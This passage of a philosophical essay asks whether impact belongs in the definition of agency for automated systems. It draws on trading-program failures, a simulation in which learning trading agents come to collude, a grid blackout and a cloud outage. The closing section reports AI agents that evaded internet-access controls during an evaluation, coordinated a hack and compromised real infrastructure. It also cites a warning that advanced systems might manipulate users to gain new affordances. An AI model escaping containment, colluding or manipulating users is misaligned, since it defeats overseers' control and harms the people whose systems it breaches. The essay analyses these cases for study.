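On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reported on the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff report at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

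At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect shares it already held. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, it would aim to sell 900 a minute, and if 30,000 had traded, it would aim for 2,700.

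The program adjusted its selling speed to trading volume, but the rule for doing so never changed. By 2:45 p.m. the market held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, so each sale could push the price down much further than it would have that morning. The program still followed the same rule. A human trader trying to protect the fund's money would probably have slowed down or stopped.

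The program's own sales can explain little of how fast it sold. If they counted towards the volume, each contract sold would lead it to sell 0.09 more in the next minute, 0.0081 more in the minute after that, and about 0.1 more in total. The rest had to come from other people's trading. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, which at 9% of volume implies that the whole market traded roughly 390,000.

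Other traders also spread the fall. At first, high-frequency traders and other firms bought many of the contracts, but they were willing to hold only a limited number. Kirilenko and colleagues find that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the program was trying to sell. Some traders bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares and funds, which carried the selling into the stock market. Falling prices there set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. The program sold only E-minis, but more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

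Another fixed rule helped end the crash. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. If the size of effects determined agency, this safeguard would have had considerable agency that afternoon.

Sources disagree about how much of the crash the sell program caused. Waddell & Reed, the fund manager that press reports identified as the seller, argued that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit" and also pointed to worrying economic news from Europe. Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, presents suggestive evidence that trading between markets broke down and left the seller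 dependent on buyers in one place. This dispute has to be settled before the program's agency can be measured by its actual impact, but not before the adaptation test can be applied.

The trading records don't show which of the other participants were adaptive. Kirilenko and colleagues find that the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' purchases stayed the same during the crash, but changed for less active market makers. The market makers could have been following a fixed rule to stop buying after a certain loss, and the high-frequency traders could have been adaptive but had no reason to abandon a pattern that still made money.

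### How the accounts classify the two programs

Applying the five accounts to these programs takes some judgement, but gives roughly these results:

| Account | Power Peg without its counter | The 2010 sell program |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Very direct impact, but little of the other three characteristics | Very direct impact and some goal-directedness |
| Dung | Probably not an agent | A simple agent, with efficacy that depends on how closely people supervised it |
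| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy between E.2 and E.4, with low goal complexity and generality | The same |
| Soltanzadeh | An agent with a great deal of agency that morning | An agent that shared its influence with many others |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent by itself | Not an agent by itself |

Dung's account separates the two programs because he requires an agent to aim for certain states. The sell program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of volume and adjusted its speed whenever volume changed. Power Peg aimed to fill an order only while its counter worked. Once the counter stopped working, the program had no state to reach, so assuming it had a goal would not help predict its behavior. On this account, Power Peg lost its agency when Knight moved the counter, seven years before the accident.

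Chan and colleagues' remark about factory robots supports the opposite conclusion. If robots have no agency because they bring about only the intended outcome, Power Peg should have gained some agency from the fault, because Knight intended none of the extra trades. The sell program carried out its instructions, so it would have less agency than Power Peg, even though it helped to disrupt the whole market.

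Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores vary here because a financial market is hard to place in their matrix. A market counts as a mediated environment if it works through people's decisions, and constrained control of a mediated environment scores E.2. An assessor might instead treat the market like a physical environment, because nobody can simply undo the trades, and judge the control to be intermediate, which gives E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also want assessors to judge a system in advance. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An assessor who relied on that review would have scored the router for dividing up customers' orders and missed the function that caused the damage.

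Soltanzadeh's account depends most on how events turned out. If someone had disconnected the eighth server after one second, Power Peg would have made about 1,500 trades instead of 4 million, and by that account it would have had very little agency.

### Whether the agent is the firm

Someone could reply that a trading program is only a tool, and that the agent is the firm that uses it. Knight did revise its rules when its actions had unwelcome effects. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate prices. It then restricted the hours of the system responsible, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these changes as too narrow, but the firm as a whole still passes the adaptation test, as does a thermostat considered together with its designers.

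The law also treated the firm as responsible. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The case, announced in 2013, was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

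The reply is right about responsibility but does not support including magnitude in the definition of agency. Knight was an agent because it could revise what it did, and it was no more of an agent after losing $460 million than after losing $7.5 million.

An overseer also learns little from the size of the impact about whether a firm can adapt fast enough to control its programs. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. During the 45 minutes of trouble, staff responded by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

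Simpler controls could have limited the damage. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to a system that could stop its orders. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such controls follow fixed rules and would have helped because they could respond before Knight's staff found the fault.

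The reply is harder to apply to the flash crash. The fund company chose the 9% rule and could have changed it, but the crash also depended on how hundreds of other people and firms reacted, so no one firm controlled the whole effect.

### Traders that learn to collude

In both these cases, people wrote the rules in advance. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ask whether programs that learn to trade by trial and error would come to collude without being told to. Colluding here means holding back in order to earn more than competition allows.

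Their simulated market trades a new asset in every round. Two or more informed traders know the asset's value at the end of the round. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, and another group of investors ignores news but buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the informed and noise traders, without knowing who placed which. If the informed traders buy heavily, the price rises towards the asset's true value and they all earn less per share. They would do best as a group by trading cautiously, but each could make a quick gain by trading more.

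Each informed trader is a program that uses Q-learning, a standard method of trial-and-error learning. It keeps a table with an estimate of the long-term profit from every possible order in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less and less often as time goes on. After each round it updates one entry in the table:

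new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to the latest experience and ρ is the weight given to future profits. The programs do not communicate and have no information about who their rivals are.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive level towards what a perfect cartel would earn. If each trader could earn 100 by competing and 120 in a cartel, profits of 110 would score 0.5. They find collusive profits across a wide range of market conditions and settings for the learning programs. More collusion made the market less liquid and moved prices further from the assets' true values.

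The programs came to collude in two ways. In the first, when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news, the last price was a good guide to how heavily the others had traded. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. A program that traded aggressively while the others were cautious would probably cause a large movement, and the others would then trade aggressively too, reducing its later profits.

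When there was a lot of noise trading, prices were too unreliable for this to work, but the programs still learned to hold back because bad luck had a more lasting effect on their learning than good luck. Suppose that aggressive trading earns 10 on average, cautious trading earns 6, and α is 0.1. Leaving future profits aside, one unlucky loss of 50 would lower the estimate for aggressive trading from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The program would then usually trade cautiously, so the low estimate would rarely be corrected. An equally lucky gain of 70 would raise the estimate to 16, but the program would keep trading aggressively, and later results would bring the estimate back down. Dou and colleagues call holding back for this reason collusion through "artificial stupidity".

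Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs without an agreement or intent cannot collude. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, and acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not apply the word to the learning bias. As in the dispute about agency, both sides can accept what the programs do and still disagree about what to call it. Dou and colleagues' results come from simulations in a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and they do not show that real trading programs collude.

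The programs pass the adaptation test while they are learning, because a change in how their orders affect prices would change their estimates and therefore their orders. They adapt less well once they stop experimenting, because a program that never trades aggressively cannot detect that doing so has become more profitable.

Giving future profits more weight strengthened the collusion that relied on punishment but had little effect on the collusion that came from the learning bias. This suggests that the programs held back because of later consequences only in the first case. By the adaptation test, the collusion that relied on punishment is more goal-directed, although both kinds do largely the same damage to the market.

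### What adaptation adds to the danger

Knight could have found its fault before trading opened by testing a flagged order on the eighth server, because Power Peg followed the same rule every time. Testing a learning program is harder because its later behaviour is not in its original code. The collusion in the simulations also required at least two informed traders, so a firm that tested its own program alone would not see it.

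A collusive strategy might change even after regulators had found it. In the simulations, reducing noise trading weakened the collusion that came from the learning bias but strengthened the collusion that relied on punishment. A reform that made prices more informative could therefore replace the first kind with the second.

Firms whose programs collude may also have no reason to look for the problem, because collusion earns them money at other traders' expense. Knight, by contrast, wanted to stop Power Peg as soon as possible because it was losing the firm's own money. Dou and colleagues add that competition authorities look for communication or evidence of shared intent, which these programs would not provide.

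Adaptation does not always make a system more dangerous. A router that could learn from its mistakes might have stopped before Knight's staff understood what was wrong, and no simulated collusion has caused a loss like Knight's $460 million in 45 minutes. But a safeguard designed for large effects can miss harm from learning programs. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have stopped Power Peg early, but a similar limit could have missed the simulated traders, because they increased their profits by trading less.

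## Controllers of power grids and cloud networks

Many of the devices that run power grids and computer networks follow fixed rules, as Power Peg did, but far more people depend on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put controllers of critical infrastructure at E.5, the top of their efficacy scale, and say systems at this level need the most rigorous oversight. But when discussing autonomy, they say systems that merely carry out predefined workflows may need very little oversight. A controller that runs part of a power grid by fixed rules seems to fit both descriptions.

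### High efficacy, low autonomy

A protective relay that disconnects equipment when the voltage passes a preset limit performs a single automated task, so it belongs at A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, where they think periodic review may be enough. It would also get the lowest scores above zero for goal complexity and generality. But if it counts as a controller of critical infrastructure, it gets the highest score for efficacy.

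Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may not have had relays in mind for E.5. Their examples are "fully autonomous humanoid or critical infrastructure controllers", and "fully autonomous" may describe the infrastructure controllers as well as the humanoid robots. But they rate autonomy on a separate scale, so fixed rules should not lower a controller's efficacy rating.

A profile can record a system's autonomy and efficacy scores without contradiction, but an overseer still has to decide what to do about them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against full autonomy unless a system's efficacy is wholly contained, but they don't discuss what to do when autonomy is low and efficacy is high.

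The two pieces of advice conflict much less if "oversight" can mean either monitoring a relay or checking its settings in advance. Continuous monitoring achieves little, because a relay acts faster than a person could intervene and always follows the same rule, but checking the settings before anyone relies on them may be vital. Engineers could follow both pieces of advice by reviewing a relay only once a year but very thoroughly. Separate scores make this approach possible, but they do not settle whether a single relay deserves E.5.

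### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout left more than 50 million people without electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). A 49-member expert panel described it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first driven by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

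Overvoltage relays protect equipment by disconnecting it, but in Spain these disconnections raised the voltage elsewhere. Many Spanish power plants were lowering the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the relays of neighbouring plants.

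The voltage was already rising for other reasons. Shortly after noon, power and voltage had begun to swing. Grid operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but lines that carry less power tend to raise the voltage. After 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage, so a plant that halved its output would also halve its absorption when more absorption was needed.

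The relays then acted in this order:

| Time | What disconnected | Size or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada that served wind and solar plants | 355 MW of generation lost |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz | 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW lost |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco, then to France | Only a direct-current link to France remained |
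| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France | Both countries' grids collapsed |

The first three steps removed 2,010 MW of generation in about 21 seconds. Slides from EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, list the causes of many disconnections as still unknown because grid operators had little information about small generators.

A second set of fixed rules, automatic load shedding, failed to stop the collapse. Load shedding disconnects some customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that generation is too low. It worked as designed on 28 April, but its designers had not planned for a collapse that began with high voltage. According to EPRG, it also raised the voltage further by disconnecting customers who were consuming reactive power.

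### The relay, its settings and the grid

The relay near Granada directly cut off 355 MW. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the European classification of grid incidents, under which that trip by itself rates 0 and the blackout rates 3. Even the 355 MW depended on how many plants shared the transformer, and the same relay would have cut off much less on a transformer serving a single small plant. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, notes that many Spanish renewable plants connect through shared substations, so one protective device can disconnect several plants at once.

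A relay's settings are more plausibly part of the relay, and some of them made the cascade worse. The panel found that many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some relays had limits set too low, and some disconnected plants instantly instead of waiting for a brief rise in voltage to pass. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked for a review of these settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". It had an interest in stressing the plants' mistakes, since the panel also criticised voltage control on the grid.

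It is harder to say whether the first relay acted wrongly. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports that the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV when the Granada transformer disconnected. But the relay was protecting the transformer's 220 kV side, so the 400 kV reading does not show that the relay's limit was too low.

The grid also had little voltage margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin between the permitted maximum and the point where they could disconnect was 0 or 5 kV. With a limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

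Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. But they had to switch these by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The disconnections spread to two whole countries because of the state of the grid, although the settings help explain which plants disconnected and when.

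### The empty address at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lost their connection to DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to software that updates DynamoDB's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another.

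A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up plans for distributing traffic among DynamoDB's machines. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that a fault in one need not stop the others. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. That night these procedures interfered with each other:

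1. One Enactor checked its plan and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date, and its procedure did not require another.
4. The second Enactor began its clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every numerical address from the record.

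The deletion also prevented the Enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS information at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure.

The effects lasted much longer. Customers' existing virtual computers kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones because the software that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, this software tried to renew its registration of so many servers that the attempts expired before it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the software.

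New virtual computers then had to wait for their network connections. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early and kept removing working equipment from service and returning it. Engineers had to switch off one of the automatic responses to these checks. Most of the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

The outage affected most AWS services in the company's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025). *AWS Outage* (heise online, 2025) reports that it also interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

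The second Enactor followed its usual clean-up procedure when it deleted an old plan, which is normally harmless. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and the Enactors emptied one. That record mattered so much because other services depended on it. The same deletion did less harm to customers who kept copies of their data in other regions, because they could still reach those copies.

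### How much of the magnitude belongs to the controller

In both cases, a small action had a large effect because of the network around it. One could still try to attribute to each controller the damage that would not have happened without it. If the voltage would have levelled off without the Granada relay's action, the whole blackout is attributed to the relay, but almost none of it is if the voltage would have kept rising and the plants near Badajoz would have disconnected anyway. The relay's rule and action are the same on either assumption.

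Damage is also hard to attribute when it had several necessary causes. If the blackout required the relay's action, the slow switching of reactors and the narrow voltage margin, then removing any one of them would have prevented the whole loss of power to 50 million people. Adding up the three effects would therefore count the same people three times. The panel identifies a combination of causes without giving each a share.

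Even when impact is judged in advance, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel judge it, it depends on the rest of the grid, so it is not a property of the relay itself. Suppose that one relay trip in 10,000 would black out 50 million people and the rest would affect nobody. The expected effect of a trip would be 50,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5,000 people without power. If the grid operator then halved the risk by automating its reactors, the expected effect would fall to 2,500, even though the relay had not changed.

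A controller's design can still limit its effects. After the outage, AWS decided to restrict how much capacity one of its load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, can remove when health checks fail. Similarly, a delay in a relay keeps it from responding to a brief rise in voltage. These limits are part of the controller and can reduce the changes it makes directly in many different networks. The damage from those changes also depends on the network, so the controller determines only part of the magnitude.

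The efficacy rating also depends on whether an assessor considers one relay or many. Each relay alone has constrained control of a physical environment, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate E.3. Rating relays one at a time misses the danger that many will respond to the same rise in voltage. Together, Spain's relays came close to comprehensive control of the country's electricity supply, which would be E.5, the highest level. But nobody designed them to act together, and the blackout served no common goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something without a goal is not an agent, so the relays as a group may not be an agent in their sense, even though they fit E.5 best.

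They can reply that they never claimed efficacy was a property of the controller alone, since they say it depends largely on a system's environment and tools. E.5 is then a reasonable score for a controller in a particular network. But an engineer could not work out the score by examining only the controller, and would have to reconsider it whenever the network changed.

### A controller that learns

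Google's cooling system for data centres has had smaller effects than the relays or the Enactors, but it is much more adaptive. It began in 2016 by recommending settings for fans and other equipment to staff, who decided whether to use them. By 2018 Google had let a new version control the equipment directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions that break safety limits or whose benefits are too uncertain, then chooses those with the lowest predicted energy use. A local controller checks the chosen actions again before carrying them out, and staff can return to fixed rules at any time.

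Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the additional data, but they do not compare the system with a version that had stopped learning. One of Google's operators said the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water, reducing the energy needed for cooling.

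Google's data center cooling AI shows that a system's impact can shrink when it moves from giving advice to acting directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the advisory version saved around 40% of cooling energy. The version that acted directly saved around 30%, and Gamble and Gao say that Google accepted smaller savings by restricting it to a narrower operating range. The two figures may not use the same baseline, but the direct version certainly had less freedom than Google could have given it.

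The cooling system passes the adaptation test if its training continues. If someone altered a valve so that opening it warmed the water instead of cooling it, the networks would make bad predictions at first, but the system would choose different actions once they had learned from the new readings. Google's safeguards might return control to the fixed rules before the networks had time to learn, and those rules would not adapt to the altered valve. An overvoltage relay fails the test because it would keep disconnecting its plant even if someone altered the plant so that disconnection damaged it.

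The cooling system could still do great harm if it let servers overheat. The amount of harm would depend on which services were using those servers and whether the services could move elsewhere, as it did when Amazon's record was empty.

The cooling system ranks above the relay in accounts that emphasise adaptation or skill. Kenton and colleagues would count the cooling system and its training process together as an agent, but not the relay by itself. The cooling system also models the results of its actions, as Miehling and colleagues require, and the relay does not. It ranks higher on Shavit and colleagues' scale because it copes with more complicated conditions and has a harder goal.

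Chan and colleagues would probably also consider the cooling system more agentic than the relay. Neither needs human approval for each action, but Google gave the cooling system an objective and left it to find suitable settings, whereas engineers specified exactly when the relay should act. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, so on their view the fault at Amazon would not make the Enactors more agentic, even though nobody intended its effects.

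Dung would probably not count the relay as an agent, because it responds to only one condition and does not work toward the same state across many kinds of situations. If he did, neither system would rank above the other overall. The cooling system would score higher on goal-directedness and autonomy, but the relay would score higher on efficacy because nobody supervises its individual actions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ranking of the two systems depends on the relay's disputed efficacy score. The cooling system's narrow limits suggest a score of E.3, constrained control of a physical environment. If the relay gets E.5, it scores higher than the cooling system on efficacy but lower on autonomy and goal complexity, so neither system ranks higher overall. If the relay also gets E.3, the cooling system scores at least as high on every dimension.

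Both systems meet Abel and colleagues' condition, so it doesn't rank one above the other. On Soltanzadeh's account, the relay could rank well above the cooling system, but only on a day like 28 April 2025. On most days the relay disconnects nothing and the cooling system has more influence.

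## Whether agency changes when only the surroundings change

The size of a system's impact depends partly on what surrounds it, as the Granada relay showed. If impact is part of agency, other people can change a system's agency without changing the system itself, by connecting it to something, ignoring what it produces, or sealing it off. A critic can argue that this is reason enough to leave impact out, because a system's degree of agency should depend only on the system.

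Suppose engineers install the same program on two identical computers and feed both the same recorded data. One computer's output goes to a screen that nobody watches, and the other's controls a city's traffic lights. The critic's argument then runs as follows:

1. If impact is part of agency, then of two systems that are otherwise alike, the one with more impact has more agency.
2. The copy that controls the traffic lights has more impact.
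3. So that copy has more agency.
4. But the two copies are exactly alike, and exact copies must have the same amount of agency.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the critic rejects the assumption that impact is part of agency. A defender of that assumption has to reject step 4, deny that the two systems are alike, or find a kind of impact that both have equally.

AlphaGo's efficacy score could also rise through a change in its surroundings alone. Its score is low because it affects only a game. If someone wired the board so that each stone opened a sluice gate, AlphaGo would be acting on a physical environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate any system that can change a physical environment at E.3 or higher. AlphaGo would still play exactly as before and would have no information about the water.

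### Patients who cannot move

Dung applies his account to people as well as machines. He says that paraplegics have no less agency than others, because they can affect the world directly in many ways, but that people with locked-in syndrome have less because they lack efficacy.

The condition affects the patient's own body, so this is not a pure case of changed surroundings. But the surroundings can change afterwards, for example if a technician installs a computer that follows the patient's gaze and uses it to work the lights, the door and a wheelchair. The patient has the same thoughts and wishes as before, but now has some efficacy by Dung's criterion, because nobody else has to step in, and loses it when the battery runs out.

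Many people would say that the computer gave the patient back some agency, which supports Dung's view. But they may only mean that the patient can do more. They would probably hesitate to say that the patient became less of an agent whenever the battery ran out.

Dung's efficacy dimension gives a stranger result when the help comes from other people. A patient who spells out instructions to a devoted carer might run a business but would still lack efficacy, because the carer carries out every instruction, whereas a patient whose computer can only switch a lamp has a little efficacy. In these cases the dimension measures independence from others, and a very dependent person can still get a great deal done.

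On Dung's account, giving patients a lower score does not lower their moral standing. He defines moral status as mattering for one's own sake, because of one's intrinsic properties. When he asks whether agency could confer moral status, he considers goal-directedness, planning and intentionality. He considers efficacy and autonomy only when he discusses whether AI systems might seize power. A critic can't fairly accuse him of demeaning patients, but can point out that he does not use efficacy to decide what anyone owes to an agent.

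### A scan that the doctor ignores

In Soltanzadeh's account, agency depends more strongly on surroundings. An ultrasound machine is not an agent when the doctor ignores its scan, but it becomes one if the same patient sees a second doctor who relies on the scan, even though the machine does the same thing both times.

On this view, a machine's agency can depend on what happens after someone switches it off. If a doctor makes a scan with the machine in the morning, switches the machine off, and decides in the afternoon whether to use the scan, nobody can know at noon whether the machine was an agent that morning.

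Soltanzadeh says the same about people. A technician's ideas about responsible product development may influence decisions at one company and have no influence at another, and he concludes that the technician's status as an agent differs between them. This is harder to accept than the conclusion about the machine. An employee whose manager ignores her could reasonably complain that she is as much an agent as her colleagues but isn't treated as one.

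He allows for that complaint. He thinks a capacity-based account works well for human rights, because whether someone is a slave or a feudal lord should make no difference to their rights. His own account is meant instead to explain how people and machines work together.

### Properties that depend on surroundings

Defenders can reject step 4 by pointing out that many real properties depend on surroundings. An astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, but weight is still a real property. *The metaphysics of dispositions*, an MIT philosophy thesis, argues that some dispositions also depend on surroundings. A disposition concerns what would happen to a thing, or what it would do, under certain conditions. The thesis gives the example of vulnerability. Something vulnerable is susceptible to harm, even if nothing is harming it now. A village becomes vulnerable to floods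 when someone removes the dyke that protects it, although every house stays the same.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that exact copies must share all their properties, but it does not show that agency is one of the properties that can differ. Physicists also have a word, "mass", for what stays the same when the astronaut travels, and critics want "agency" to mean what stays the same when a program is moved. That is what a person needs to know to predict how a program will behave in a new place, though someone who already works beside it may care more about what it can do where it is now.

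### Whether the tools are part of the system

A defender can also say that more than the surroundings has changed. A language model that can run code and send e-mail is a different system from the model alone, so the two may differ in agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a framework for governing agentic AI, fits this reply because it defines a system's capabilities as the actions the system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources available to it. Giving a model a new tool can therefore give the system a new capability.

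*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats internet access and the ability to run code as affordances, meaning opportunities to affect the world that a system's environment provides. Affordances partly determine how close a system gets to the upper limit of its inherent capabilities. In these terms, a developer who connects a model to the internet changes the model's surroundings but not its inherent capabilities.

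*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries with their environments, and that the choice among them is arbitrary. It also says that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on a similar choice. The paper calls the set of these choices a reference frame and concludes that a system has agency only relative to such a frame.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest. But a measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, just as a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative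 to the ground.

However, frame-dependence helps defenders less than they might hope. If people can choose whether to count the e-mail program as part of the system, they also choose whether connecting it changed the system or only its surroundings, so the defender still needs a reason for preferring one boundary.

A tool can reasonably be counted as part of a system when it takes part in how the system chooses. A browser meets this test because a model can read what it finds there and change its plan. Sluice gates wired to AlphaGo's board do not, because AlphaGo cannot detect them or use them to win.

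A system's audience is even less like a part of it than its tools are. If a company offers a chatbot to a thousand people on Monday and to a hundred million on Tuesday, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would expect its efficacy to rise sharply, but hardly anyone would say that the company had built a different system. The reply therefore works for tools that a system can use, but fails when the system's impact grows only because it reaches more people.

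Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise the problem. They call agentic profiles dynamic and ask when one agent becomes a different agent and when its profile needs revising. They leave these questions open, note that software licensing faces the same difficulty, and recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. This is sensible advice, but a profile that goes out of date whenever the deployment changes describes the deployment as much as the agent.

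### Possible impact, and where

Counting possible instead of actual impact removes the oddest results. The ultrasound machine could have influenced either doctor, so it would be equally an agent for both. Soltanzadeh could not make this change without giving up his position, because he criticises capacity-based accounts for defining agency by what an entity could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can make it easily, since they already judge impact in advance.

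It is less clear what "possible" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This sets aside whether the system ever does try. But success also depends on where it tries. A sealed-off program would fail to send an e-mail, and the same program with a network connection would succeed. Somebody has to choose the environment, and none of the obvious choices gives defenders what they want:

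- Assessors could use the environment that the system is in now. The copy wired to the traffic lights then has more possible impact than the copy wired to the screen, and the original argument applies again.
- They could count every environment in which someone might put the system. Almost everything would then get a very high score, including a light switch, because an engineer could connect the switch to a dam.
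- They could test all systems in one standard environment. Exact copies would get the same score, but the score would show how well a system uses a fixed set of means, and not how much it can affect where it actually works.

Whoever designs the standard environment can also influence the score. A developer who wanted a low score could leave out the internet connection, and a cautious regulator could add a bank account.

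Another possibility is to average over the environments in which the system is likely to operate:

expected impact = Σ p(e) × impact in e

where p(e) is the probability that the system will operate in environment e. Suppose a program would affect nobody while sealed off and a million people once connected. If there is a 1% chance that its owner will connect it, its expected impact is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 people. If the owner then signs a contract that raises the chance to 50%, the figure becomes 500,000. The program would have become much more of an agent because of a signature.

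All these choices assume that only people decide which environment the system will be in. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that this may not hold for advanced systems, which might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them further affordances. A system that can obtain new connections for itself has some influence over which environment it will be in.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation affected real systems (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls intended to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's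 premises for six days, describe a hack that the agents coordinated over several days in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

An assessor scoring these agents beforehand by expected impact would probably have given them a low score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign at most E.3 in their matrix to a system confined to a simulation, although they note that safety researchers worry about capable agents escaping.

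Defenders can blame the estimate instead of the definition, and the evidence partly supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. Someone who had put these facts together could have given a higher score under the same definition.

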